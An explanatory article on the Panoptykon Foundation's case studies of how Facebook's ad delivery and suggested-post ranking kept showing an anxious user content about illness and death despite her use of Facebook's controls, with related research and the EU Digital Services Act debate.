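# Panoptykon Foundation's "Algorithms of Trauma" case studies of Facebook

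## What are the "Algorithms of Trauma" studies, and how does Facebook choose what a user sees?

"Algorithms of Trauma" is a pair of case studies of what Facebook showed one woman. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw group that defends civil liberties against surveillance, carried them out in 2021 and 2023 with Piotr Sapieżyński, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. The woman, given the pseudonym "Joanna", has health anxiety. She complained that her feed, the stream of posts and ads that a user scrolls through, kept showing her content about illness and death. Panoptykon wanted to know whether Facebook's settings would let her stop this, and concluded both times that they would not.

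### Joanna's complaint

At the time of the first study, Joanna was a young woman with a toddler. One of her parents had died of cancer, and becoming a mother had made her even more sensitive about health. Anna Obem and Karolina Iwańska of Panoptykon told her story in *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), an article for EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups to which Panoptykon belongs. The ads that troubled her were about cancer, genetic disorders and other serious conditions, and some were crowdfunding appeals for sick children or young adults. Obem and Iwańska wrote that the ads fed her anxiety and reminded her of a past trauma.

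Joanna objected to the pattern of ads she saw, which resulted from Facebook's choices about what to show her. Her complaint doesn't depend on any single ad having broken a rule. An appeal for a child with cancer, for example, is a legitimate ad.

The Panoptykon Foundation published the study of her ads on 28 September 2021, and the *Financial Times* covered it. The second study examined unpaid posts that Facebook labels "suggested for you", which Joanna found especially hard to bear. Panoptykon and Sapieżyński followed her feed in June and July 2023. The results came out that December, first in a podcast episode, which Wróblewska's *Worried about your health?* (2023) announced on Panoptykon's website. They appeared a day later in a press release with the same title in Polish, Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023).

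### The earlier work on election ads

Panoptykon had come to the subject through political advertising. Together with the ePaństwo Foundation and the analytics company Sotrender, it monitored Facebook ads in the Polish parliamentary election of October 2019 and published the results in *Who (really) targets you* (2020). At the time, people feared microtargeting, in which a party divides voters into small groups and exploits the weak points of each. This fear followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users to influence elections.

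The researchers identified 17,673 ads from parties and candidates and found little microtargeting, with parties mostly choosing broad audiences. However, they estimated that ads on issues relevant to elderly people were more likely to be shown to the elderly, even though these ads were aimed at every age group. The Panoptykon Foundation attributed this to Facebook's own optimisation but admitted that it could not see how that optimisation worked.

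An episode from the same project resembles Joanna's case. In May 2019 a pregnant woman saw a political ad about prenatal screening. When she asked Facebook why, it answered that she was interested in "medicine". At that time, Facebook's explanations gave only the advertiser's criterion with the largest potential audience, so if the advertiser had picked both "medicine" and "pregnancy", she would have been told only about "medicine". The explanations also left out Facebook's own part in choosing her, so she could not tell whether the advertiser or Facebook had singled her out, or why.

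### How an ad reaches a feed

The advertiser and the platform both help determine who sees an ad. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), which Sapieżyński co-wrote, calls the advertiser's part ad targeting and the platform's part ad delivery. In targeting, the advertiser defines who may see the ad, sets a budget and names a goal, such as clicks or sales. In delivery, the platform decides which of those people see it.

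Both depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, this data includes what users post and like, how long they spend on a page, what they do on sister services such as Instagram, and which outside websites they visit, if those sites carry Facebook's tracking code. Algorithms compare this data with that of other users and look for correlations. One result is the inferred interest, a label such as "oncology" or "genetic disorder" that Facebook attaches to an account because of the user's activity.

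An inferred interest in an illness does not mean that the user has it. Facebook's spokesperson Tom Channick told The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology companies, that the categories are not based on medical history and that Facebook assigns people to them based on their activity on Facebook, such as the pages they like. He may well be right, but that is little comfort to someone in Joanna's position, because a woman who reads about tumours out of fear leaves much the same record of activity as a medical student.

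Advertisers can then choose among these labels, along with age, sex and location. They can also upload a list of their own customers, or ask Facebook to find people who resemble them. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) gives examples of how drug companies used the labels. The maker of a migraine drug aimed ads at people with an interest in the "international classification of headache disorders". Ads for Syprine, which treats a rare inherited condition, went to people with an interest in "genetic disorder". Some of the chosen interests were much less closely related to the illness. Merck advertised its cancer treatment Keytruda to people interested in Corona beer and bourbon, among others.

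So far the advertiser has only said who may see the ad. Each time Facebook has room for an ad in somebody's feed, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person, and the highest bid does not always win. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, by Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Facebook's parent company Meta, describes a total value that combines the bid with the ad's relevance. Relevance combines a machine-learning estimate of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser is paying for with a judgement of the ad's quality.

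A hypothetical example shows how this affects an anxious user. Suppose a charity raising money for a child with a rare muscle disease targets all adults in Poland, selects no interests, and bids 1 złoty per click. A furniture shop advertising a sofa to the same audience bids 3 złoty. For simplicity, assume that an ad's auction score is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, ignoring ad quality. For a typical user, Facebook predicts a 0.5% chance of a click on the appeal and 1% on the sofa ad. The charity scores 0.005 and the shop scores 0.03, so the user sees the sofa. Another user has anxiously opened a dozen such appeals, so Facebook predicts a 6% chance that she will click on this one. The charity now scores 0.06 and the shop still scores 0.03, so she sees the sick child. The charity did not target anxious people or people interested in illness. Deleting every health label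 from her account would not change the result as long as Facebook based its prediction on her past clicks.

Sapieżyński had already helped to measure the effect of delivery with real ads. For *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), he and his co-authors bought hundreds of Facebook ads and targeted them at identical audiences, so that only the content differed. The viewers of bodybuilding ads could be over 80% male, and those of cosmetics ads over 90% female. The researchers then made the pictures so transparent that a person would see only a blank white square, but delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Since viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, the researchers inferred that Facebook's software had classified the images and predicted their appeal from the start.

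Meta does not dispute the general point. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on randomly divided users. With neutral delivery and similar settings, each version should have reached similar people, but 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics showed a difference above a common threshold for a meaningful one. Burtch and colleagues call this intentional, since advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform once the algorithm has found its audience. Some of the gap comes from the advertisers' settings. In the few tests where every version had the same goal, targeting, budget, bidding and placement, the researchers found no evidence of imbalance. This is slightly at odds with the 2019 results, though those experiments deliberately used content that appeals much more to some groups than to others, which is also the kind of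 content at issue in Joanna's feed.

Advertisers have had less and less say in who sees their ads. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, describe how Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024 and introduced Advantage+, a set of AI tools that find an audience without requiring the advertiser to name any interests. Advertisers like the charity in the example, which used no health targeting, are now fairly common.

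### Suggested posts

Ads are only part of a feed. *Bad Ads* (Riley, 2025), a study for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, divides the rest into organic content, which comes from friends and pages the user follows, and suggested content, which consists of unpaid posts from accounts the user does not follow. No advertiser defines an audience or places a bid for suggested posts, so the distinction between targeting and delivery does not apply, and Facebook alone decides who sees them.

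Facebook chooses what each user sees with a recommender system, an algorithm that selects and orders content. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, one such system supplies posts from friends and followed pages, while others supply suggestions and ads. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a process that starts by gathering public posts and removing those that violate Facebook's rules for content and recommendations. The system then uses signals about the remaining posts, including how the user has engaged with similar content, to predict which ones she will find most relevant and valuable. Those posts appear higher in her feed.

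Facebook cannot directly observe whether a post was "valuable" to a user. It can observe that she opened it, commented on it or came back for more, but people also do these things with content that upsets them. A person with health anxiety will find it very hard to ignore a headline about a harmless-looking symptom that turned out to be cancer, because she needs to rule the symptom out. Facebook then records her click as a sign of interest and ranks similar posts higher. Sapieżyński said in the Panoptykon Foundation's press release that Facebook's algorithm treats a user's engagement with content as equivalent to her wanting to receive it. Riley argues more broadly that advertising revenue depends on attention, and that inflammatory or harmful material is often good at holding it.

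Meta would presumably reply that it measures more than engagement. It asks people in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts they will find worthwhile. It also predicts which content is problematic and should reach fewer people. In principle, both can correct a ranking based on engagement, but outsiders cannot see how much they count against a long record of clicks. Sapieżyński's account is also an inference from how such systems generally work and from what he saw in one feed. A survey average may also be of little help here, since a story about a young man's sudden death might be worth most readers' time and still be something Joanna should not see.

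### What each control is for

Facebook gives its users several ways to object, and they act at different points in this process.

A user can remove an inferred interest in her ad settings, and advertisers can then no longer use it to target her. The Panoptykon Foundation pointed out in its election report that removal does nothing else. Facebook keeps the data behind the inference and can still use them to predict what she will click. In the example, removal would have stopped the maker of Syprine from finding her through "genetic disorder" but would have made no difference to the charity.

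Facebook promises more for the ad topic control, which at the time of the first study let users ask to "See fewer" ads about a topic such as parenting. The later wording is "See less". Castleman and Korolova reproduce Facebook's description, which says that the user "won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers cannot target her through an interest in it. The promise of fewer ads can only be true if the control affects delivery as well as targeting, because plenty of ads on a topic reach people without any interest targeting. Facebook adds that some ads on the topic may still appear, and invites the user to hide those one by one. The control is also not easy to find by chance. According to directions Wróblewska gave podcast listeners in 2023, the list of ad topics was six taps away on a phone, starting from the user's profile picture.

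Neither of these ad settings affects suggested posts, which users can control with a hide-post button on each post. In Joanna's Polish version, the button was labelled "I don't want to see this". It removes the post and is supposed to affect the ranking of later ones. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, says that hiding a post "will train our systems to deliver fewer posts like it in the future". Unlike the ad topic control, the button doesn't let a user name a subject, so she can only object to posts one at a time, and the system has to infer what they have in common. It also still has a record of the user's earlier clicks, which resemble those of people who like such stories, and these can offset her objections. Users can also "snooze" all suggested posts for 30 days at a time.

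## What did the two studies do, and what did they find?

In both studies, Panoptykon and Sapieżyński followed Joanna's feed for about two months and counted how much of it dealt with subjects that distressed her. She also used Facebook's controls so the researchers could see whether this content became rarer. The 2021 study looked at ads and the ad settings, and the 2023 study looked at suggested posts and the hide-post button.

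Joanna had brought her complaint to Panoptykon, as its lawyer Dorota Głowacka explained in *Platforms’ algorithms and recommender systems are dangerous for democracy*, an article from Civitates, a fund that supports civil society groups in Europe. So the researchers started with a user who already believed her feed was full of illness.

### Joanna's ads in 2021

Panoptykon analysed over 2,000 ads from two months of Joanna's feed, or roughly 33 a day. Obem and Iwańska reported in their article for EDRi that about one in five was related to health, which is six or seven a day. A significant portion of the health ads showed terminally ill children or referred to fertility problems, though they did not give an exact figure.

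The researchers also found 21 health-related interests attached to her account, including "oncology", "cancer awareness", "neoplasm" (a medical word for a tumour), "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy" (a rare inherited disease that weakens the muscles). Obem and Iwańska wrote that Facebook had "most likely" inferred these from what Joanna did on and off the platform, but only Facebook knew for certain. Joanna used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, to ask Facebook which personal data it had used to infer the interests and to deliver particular ads to her. By early October 2021 she had not received a meaningful answer.

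Obem and Iwańska did not explain how the researchers captured the ads, who decided which ads were about health, or what rule they used. The rule affects the result, because an ad for vitamins might well count as a health ad, but seeing one is very different from seeing an appeal for a dying child. The researchers must also have had some record of the advertisers' criteria, because they reported what happened to ads targeted through particular interests. The most likely source is the explanation that Facebook attaches to each ad, and Panoptykon had found in its election study that those explanations were incomplete.

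### Changing the ad settings

Joanna used the ad topic control to ask for fewer ads about parenting. These ads became less common at first, but then increased again. Meanwhile, Facebook added "Parenting" and "Childcare" to the interests advertisers could use to target her. Facebook's later description of the control, which Castleman and Korolova reproduced, rules out targeting through such an interest. If Facebook made the same promise in 2021, it seems to have broken it here.

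Removing the health interests had a clearer effect. Ads based on those interests disappeared from Joanna's feed, which shows that some advertisers had been using her health interests to target her. But Facebook soon inferred new ones, such as "Intensive Care Unit", "Preventative Healthcare" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging", so she would have had to clear the list repeatedly.

Neither change appears to have affected the ads that Obem and Iwańska considered the most problematic, which were about prenatal and infant health. The total number of disturbing ads rose and fell during the experiment, and after two months it was back to nearly its original level.

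The size of these drops and rebounds is hard to judge because Obem and Iwańska graphed the health-related and parenting-related ads but gave no figures in the text for the starting level, the lowest point or the end. A return to "nearly" the original level could still mean a small lasting improvement. Obem and Iwańska also did not give the dates when Joanna changed each setting. If she made the changes close together, part of the drop after one might be due to the other. If the two months of ads cover the weeks after the changes, the one-in-five share is an average that includes the temporary dips.

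### Was Facebook's delivery responsible?

Panoptykon concluded that removing sensitive interests limits what advertisers can do but does not affect Facebook's own profiling and ad delivery. The evidence for the claim about profiling is good, because the researchers saw new labels appear after Joanna had removed the old ones. Perhaps she had kept reading about hospitals and scans and Facebook was responding to that, but it was still drawing conclusions about her health after she had objected to them.

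The claim about delivery requires more inference, because the researchers could see which ads reached Joanna but not the decisions behind them. Their observations do fit Panoptykon's account. When advertisers could no longer use the removed interests, she still saw many health ads, as one would expect if Facebook predicted that she would click on them.

However, advertisers have other ways to reach a young mother. Riley lists the age of a parent's children among the details they can select. A company selling infant formula could have found Joanna this way, and deleting "oncology" from her account would not have prevented it. A user may also see fewer ads showing sick children for a while after a large crowdfunding campaign ends, even though Facebook is treating her the same way. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed every advertiser's full criteria and Facebook's predictions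 about Joanna, but they had no access to the predictions.

This uncertainty matters for deciding who was at fault, but less for Joanna's original question. She still saw infant health ads after using the settings Facebook gave her, whether the ads came from an advertiser's choice or from Facebook's algorithm.

### The suggested posts of 2023

After the first study, according to Riley, Joanna noticed more and more suggested posts on the themes she had tried to remove from her ads. The researchers counted the suggested posts in her feed for just under two months in June and July 2023. They found more than 2,500, of which 1,416 (over 56%) were on themes she had described as toxic. The Panoptykon Foundation put the average at 27 toxic posts a day.

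Panoptykon's press release quoted several headlines from these posts. One was about a couple who came back from a dream holiday and died within four hours of each other. Another was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be a symptom of inoperable lung cancer. A third was a question about itchy armpits, with a warning that one possible cause was especially dangerous.

The 27 toxic posts a day in 2023 and the six or seven health ads of 2021 are counts of different things, so they don't show that Joanna's feed had become about four times worse. In 2021 the researchers counted ads about health. In 2023 they counted unpaid posts that Joanna found toxic, including posts about the sudden deaths of young people, so neither figure covers her whole feed.

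It made sense to let Joanna define the category, since the question was whether she could get rid of posts she didn't want. But Panoptykon did not explain in the press release how the researchers collected the posts or who sorted them. Joanna may have judged each one herself, or somebody else may have applied her list of themes. Another person reading the same feed might have counted somewhat more or fewer than 1,416, but the total would still be large unless they disagreed about a great many posts.

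Neither Obem and Iwańska's article nor the press release includes any measurement of how this content affected Joanna's health. Joanna told the *Financial Times* in 2021, in remarks Riley quotes, that she did not blame Facebook for causing her anxiety but felt that it was exploiting the anxiety and making it worse. In the press release, the therapist Joanna Flis cited University of Arkansas research according to which five hours a day on social media increases the risk of anxiety disorders. Flis thought that constant exposure to posts about illness and death was bound to affect a person's nervous system. Her view is plausible, but it is a clinician's opinion about people in general, and Panoptykon did not report how many hours Joanna spent on Facebook.

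### A week of hiding posts

For one week, Joanna clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness, or about 190 times if such posts kept arriving at the average rate. Then she stopped and waited. She said she would open Facebook hoping to find fewer of these posts, "but it didn't happen". She also described weeks in which a dozen or more posts dealt with the same odd accident, murder or death, and thought Facebook could at least have stopped repeating a single story.

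According to Panoptykon's press release, using the button changes nothing. Wróblewska wrote, a little more carefully, when announcing the podcast episode that the buttons "do not work as they promise". On its website, Panoptykon introduced a longer article about the study, *Anxious about your health?*, by warning that there was little point in telling Facebook which posts you do not want to see.

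Riley, who drew on that longer article, writes that the number of unwanted posts fell during the first few days but later rose above its pre-experiment level. Taken literally, this contradicts the press release, because it means the button had an effect for a few days.

The press release most likely gives the end result, while Riley describes how Joanna's feed got there. A short improvement followed by a relapse would have left her no better off, and her own remarks are about the time after she had stopped clicking. Riley's version is probably closer to the data, because it is more specific and an organisation campaigning against Facebook would have little reason to invent an initial improvement. If he is right, Facebook did register Joanna's objections, but their effect soon wore off.

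It is less certain that the number of posts ended up higher than before, because neither Riley nor the press release gives daily figures. If toxic posts arrived independently at an average of 27 a day, chance alone would put nearly one day in three outside the range from 22 to 32. The real swings were probably larger, since a single accident could produce a dozen posts in a week. A small rise over a few days would therefore be weak evidence of a real increase, but a doubling over several weeks would be hard to explain by chance.

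The number of toxic posts Joanna saw also depends on how much she scrolled. She was opening Facebook to look for an improvement, and if this made her scroll for longer, she would have seen more toxic posts even if their share of the feed had stayed the same. Comparing the share before and after the week of hiding would have avoided this problem, but the published share of 56% covers the whole study.

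### Why did hiding posts not help?

Panoptykon offered two explanations in its press release and ran them together, although they describe different mechanisms and lead to different predictions.

One possible explanation is that clicking the hide-post button itself counts as engagement, so that every click meant to get rid of such posts brings more of them, but this seems unlikely. There is a partial precedent. Panoptykon Foundation and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* (2023), a briefing written with a network of campaign groups, reports that Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts, so an angry reaction helped a post to spread. But people also use the angry face to agree with a post about something outrageous, while nobody hides a post to show approval, so it would be a strange mistake to count the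 two in the same way. The explanation also fits badly with the initial fall that Riley reports, because the posts should have multiplied during the week in which Joanna was clicking most.

Sapieżyński's own explanation was that although Joanna had told Facebook she was not interested in the subject, the history of her activity still resembled that of people who engaged with such posts. He was describing collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will want from the behaviour of similar users. Hiding posts for a week did not remove years of clicks from her history, so the people most similar to her would still be those who read about tumours and sudden deaths.

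This fits the evidence better, because it would explain why the posts came back after a brief dip, as the week of objections became a small part of a much longer record. It doesn't explain as well why they rose above the original level, since her record after that week should have looked slightly less like those of willing readers. Hiding the posts may have made her spend more time on them, though this is a guess. She had to stop at each one and read enough to see that it was about illness or death, and a system that measures attention could have counted this as interest. That would combine the two explanations.

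The researchers did not test either mechanism. They could have asked Joanna to spend a week hiding posts about something harmless, such as gardening. If hiding counts as engagement, she should then have seen more gardening posts. They could also have opened a new account with no history of reading about illness and hidden every health post from the start. If Joanna's old clicks were the obstacle, the button should have worked much better there.

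Panoptykon knew that these were open questions. In the briefing, published a few months before the results, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech asked the platforms how a request to see less of something affects the mix of suggested content, and how they distinguish negative engagement from positive. The two groups also acknowledged that a lack of data had hindered researchers trying to establish which features of a recommender system cause which harms. By December, Panoptykon was telling journalists as fact that clicking the button is a form of engagement, although the study had not established this.

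## How did Meta respond, and do the findings hold beyond one user?

In 2021, Meta defended itself by arguing that it had never promised to remove every distressing ad. A spokesperson told the *Financial Times* (quoted by Riley) that "removing interests or hiding topics will not stop every related ad", and that Facebook therefore offers several ways to improve the ads people see. Facebook's help page for the ad topic control carries a similar warning.

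Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2023 study. The Panoptykon Foundation's press release contains no comment from the company, and Wróblewska credits nobody from Meta as a participant in the podcast episode.

### Did the controls fail, or did Meta promise very little?

Panoptykon objected that the number of disturbing ads had returned almost to its starting level. The spokesperson's warning that some ads will get through is true, but it does not address that objection. Whether Facebook broke a promise depends on which control Joanna was using.

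Facebook's spokesperson claimed only that removing inferred interests would have a limited effect. The new health labels Facebook gave Joanna defeated her purpose in removing them, but they did not contradict that claim.

Facebook promised users of the ad topic control fewer ads on the topic they chose, and when Castleman and Korolova tried it in 2024, they saw a message saying this would happen "soon". Joanna's parenting ads came back, so Facebook kept this promise only temporarily, if at all. Meta could still argue that "fewer" means fewer than she would otherwise have seen. If advertisers were buying more parenting ads by the end of the study, the control might have been reducing the number she saw without her noticing.

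Meta mentions no time limit in its promise about the hide-post button, but Deceptive Patterns' *Facebook's Content Filtering System Criticized* (2024) describes a user's complaint about a confirmation message in which Facebook promised fewer such posts only "for a while". This is weak evidence, because the site collects examples of manipulative design without verifying them. If the message was real, Facebook offered roughly the brief dip that Riley describes, though this was not what Joanna wanted.

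This narrow reading of the promises helps Meta answer the charge that it misled people, but it also supports much of Panoptykon's case, because it means the settings were never going to block all of this content for Joanna.

Meta also held evidence that could have settled part of the dispute. As of October 2021, Joanna still had not received a full answer to her GDPR request. A full answer might have shown how much her own activity contributed to the ads that remained after she changed her settings.

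### The ad categories Meta removed

In late 2021 Meta announced that advertisers would no longer be able to target people by interests connected with health conditions, race, religion, political causes or sexual orientation. According to The Markup's *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022), the change took effect on 19 January 2022. Facebook had removed a smaller set of labels in 2018, including "binge-eating disorder awareness", and claimed then that it did not create ad audiences involving users' medical conditions.

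Meta may well have created the labels without medical records, but at least some advertisers used them to guess who was ill. The Markup and the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* examined ads shown to a panel of more than 600 people in Germany. They found a drug company advertising HIV treatment to users with interests such as "Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS" and "National AIDS Trust". One panel member saw versions of these ads more than 120 times in five months. A representative of ClinLife, a clinical trial company, told the newspaper that the company's strategy is to assume that people with an interest in a disease have that disease.

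The removal was also incomplete. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) describes a search of Facebook's advertising tools at the end of January 2022. The options "Autism Awareness" and "Diabetes mellitus awareness" were gone, but "Epidemiology of autism" and "Sugar substitute" remained. The medical device company Medtronic had used "Sugar substitute" to advertise an insulin pen. Meta spokesperson Dale Hogan replied that removal was "an ongoing process" and that the company would delete other options it judged sensitive. Meta deleted several after The Markup asked about them.

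Even a complete removal would have left much of Joanna's problem unsolved, because it would have limited advertisers but not Facebook's own ad delivery. Parenthood also wasn't among the sensitive subjects, so companies could still target mothers with ads about infant health. The change probably did help people who mainly worried that advertisers could single them out by their illness.

### What one feed can show

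Joanna sought Panoptykon out, so her case cannot show how common the problem is. Self-selection can also distort a before-and-after comparison, because people tend to complain when things are at their worst, and a feed at its worst is likely to improve a little on its own. That could explain some of the early improvement in Joanna's ads, but not why the ads came back. If anything, it would have made the controls look more effective than they were.

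A more serious problem is that Panoptykon did not compare Joanna with a similar user who left her settings alone. The supply of ads changes from week to week, so the conclusion that the controls had no lasting effect depends on assuming that, without the controls, the number of disturbing ads would have stayed about the same. That assumption is reasonable over two months, but the study did not test it.

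Other researchers could not easily apply Joanna's own definition of a toxic post to different users. A written scoring rule would have made comparisons easier. Castleman and Korolova, for example, gave a childcare ad a full point for relevance to parenting and a toy ad half a point.

Still, one case shows that a user can follow Facebook's instructions and see almost as many unwanted ads two months later. Other people have described similar experiences. Riley describes a woman who, after a miscarriage, repeatedly searched Google for "miscarriage" in the hope that Facebook would stop showing her ads for prams and baby products. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people with a history of disordered eating said that targeted ads worsened their anxiety about food and exercise. These accounts make it unlikely that Joanna's complaint was an isolated case, but they do not measure how well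 the controls work.

There is better evidence that some users see more unwelcome ads than others. For their 2023 study of problematic Facebook ads, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues followed 132 people for three months and classified more than 32,000 of the ads those people saw. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ads, which included scams and clickbait. For 22% of the problematic ads, the advertiser had chosen no specific audience, and the researchers inferred that Facebook's ad delivery was partly responsible for the imbalance.

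This supports Panoptykon's claim that harmful patterns can arise without an advertiser seeking out vulnerable people. It is less direct evidence about Joanna. A crowdfunding appeal that upsets her is neither a scam nor clickbait, and the researchers compared demographic groups, while her trouble came from her personal history.

### A randomised test of the ad topic control

Castleman and Korolova's study included a comparison group, which Panoptykon's lacked. In early 2024 they recruited 201 Facebook users through the survey site Prolific. They assigned 110 people with young children to the topic of parenting and 91 people with an interest in dieting or fitness to body weight control. Participants shared ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic and then share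 the ads they saw.

In all, 74 people used the control, 46 for parenting and 28 for weight. That is fewer than half of each group, so some people who were asked to use it may not have, which would make the comparison less random. The table shows the average share of ads related to the topic, counting partly related ads as half.

| Topic | Group | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
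| Parenting | Left settings alone | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Weight control | Left settings alone | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| Weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |

Between the first and last rounds, the share of parenting ads fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who used the "See less" control and rose by 6.1 points among the others, a difference of 8.5 points. The share of weight ads rose in both groups, but by 5.6 points less among people who had used the control.

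Both differences favour the control, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.229 for parenting and p = 0.129 for weight). If the control did nothing, chance would produce differences at least this large in roughly 23% and 13% of such experiments, respectively.

Castleman and Korolova concluded that the control was ineffective, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They collected at most 22 ads from each person, and only seven in the last round, when a single ad could change someone's share by 14 percentage points. Most participants had seen no related ads in the first round, so a few people who saw several could move the average. The results are consistent with either no effect or a modest one. By the last round, the gap between the groups was about five points for either topic, which would mean one or two fewer related ads a day for someone who sees 33 ads a day, as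 Joanna did.

The weight-control results also show how misleading a single feed can be. The share of weight ads tripled among people who marked "See less", but it rose more among people who left their settings alone. Someone who marked "See less" and watched only their own feed might have decided that the control was useless or even harmful. Joanna's study could not have detected a benefit of this kind because it covered only her feed.

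The researchers probably caused part of the rise in both groups. After the first round, they asked the 141 participants who had seen no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, and they repeated the request later. They had checked that these sites carried Facebook's tracking code. The visits imitated the behaviour of people who keep reading about a subject after asking to see less of it, as Joanna may have done. They also made the test harder for the control to pass, because a company can target people who have visited its website without using an interest label. The researchers gave the instruction in both groups, so it should not have favoured either one, but the levels in the table are weak evidence about an ordinary feed.

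One comparison within the study is especially relevant to Joanna. Among parents who marked "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The control may therefore work badly for young mothers and well for people whom Facebook has little other reason to regard as likely customers. However, the p-value of 0.021 rises to 0.085 after a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers found no such difference for ads about weight control, so this is still mainly a good hypothesis for a larger study to test.

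Castleman and Korolova blamed the weak results on Advantage+, Meta's tools for finding an audience without named interests. For most of the 222 related ads in the last round, Facebook's explanations listed only general criteria such as age, language or being in the United States, which fits this account. But Facebook does not say which ads use Advantage+, so the researchers could not test the idea directly. They suggested a longer study like Panoptykon's with more participants, to combine the strengths of both studies.

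### Do hide buttons work elsewhere?

No independent audit of Facebook's hide-post button appears to have come out since Panoptykon's. In December 2023 Panoptykon announced that it would repeat its study, but Riley, writing in April 2025, describes only the first two case studies. The closest recent evidence is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested TikTok's "Not interested" button. Sapieżyński worked on both projects, so they aren't entirely independent, but the TikTok study used a much stricter method.

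The team used software to operate TikTok accounts on simulated phones. They trained an account by having it watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Some of these accounts skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not interested".

In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the share shown to accounts with no interest in cooking. The team then ran 15 experiments across the three topics. In most of them, the button reduced unwanted videos more than skipping did.

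This counts against Panoptykon's suggestion that clicking a hide button is just another form of engagement. The TikTok accounts watched each video in full before objecting to it, and the objection still worked. Facebook may treat such clicks differently, but a feed that learns from attention can evidently respond to them too.

Kaplan and colleagues also examined what happened when accounts stopped objecting to a topic and began watching it again. When the accounts had previously skipped the videos, the videos returned in all five experiments on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on sports betting. When the accounts had used the button instead, the videos returned in two of five experiments each for cooking and fitness, and less often for sports betting.

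Something similar may have happened to Joanna. She stopped clicking after a week. If she then opened the headlines that frightened her, she was behaving like the accounts in which the topic came back, but Panoptykon did not say in its press release whether she did. Her case was also harder than those of the TikTok test accounts, because they had a history of a few hundred videos and she had used Facebook for much longer.

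Interviews with users give mixed results. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to steer their recommendations, 21 participants reported marking posts "Not interested", making it the most common form of explicit feedback. Some of them found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a measurable change may still fall short of what the user expected. Halving the number of toxic posts in Joanna's feed would have counted as a success in an experiment, but she would still have seen 13 or 14 a day.

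Auditors with access to a platform's internal systems could in principle answer questions that outsiders cannot. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews the resulting reports. On recommender systems, the reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two services have different users. TikTok's auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether users' choices had changed the recommendations properly throughout the audit period. The review also found that these audits overlook how users experience the controls, which was the subject of Joanna's study.

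### Feed controls in 2026

Meta has since described feed controls that come closer to what Joanna wanted. Its *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, describes "Hidden Words", which hides suggested posts if their captions or hashtags contain words the user has listed, and "Your Algorithm" or "Dear Algo", which lets users name topics they want to see more or less of. The page covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads together but does not cover ad settings, and Meta notes that the available controls vary by region and device.

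With a word filter, the system doesn't have to infer what the user wants to avoid, as it does with the hide-post button. A filter would probably have caught the post about inoperable lung cancer, but many of the posts that troubled Joanna had no medical term in the headline. To block the Polish headlines in Panoptykon's press release, she would have needed to filter "zmarł" (he died), "zmarli" (they died) and "nie żyje" (is dead), and even then the question about itchy armpits would have got through. Blocking a topic such as "illness" would be easier, but it would catch that question only if the system recognised it as a post about illness.

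## How were the studies used in the debate over the Digital Services Act, and what does the law now require?

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the European Parliament was still working on it when Panoptykon published its first study in September 2021. Panoptykon used Joanna's case to support demands it had already made. The EU adopted the law in October 2022. It lets users like Joanna opt out of Facebook's personalised feed, but it doesn't give them the right to keep that feed without posts about illness.

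### What Panoptykon asked for in 2021

In their article for EDRi, Obem and Iwańska used the study to argue that the DSA should restrict platforms' use of algorithmic predictions in both advertising and recommendations. They also argued that people should be able to use a platform through independent interfaces, including recommender systems that other companies or non-profit groups would run on top of it.

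Under the second proposal, Facebook would still store the posts, but a provider chosen by the user would decide which ones she saw. Joanna might have picked a service, run by a patients' organisation, that left out stories about sudden deaths. She would then have depended less on controls designed by a company that earns money from her attention.

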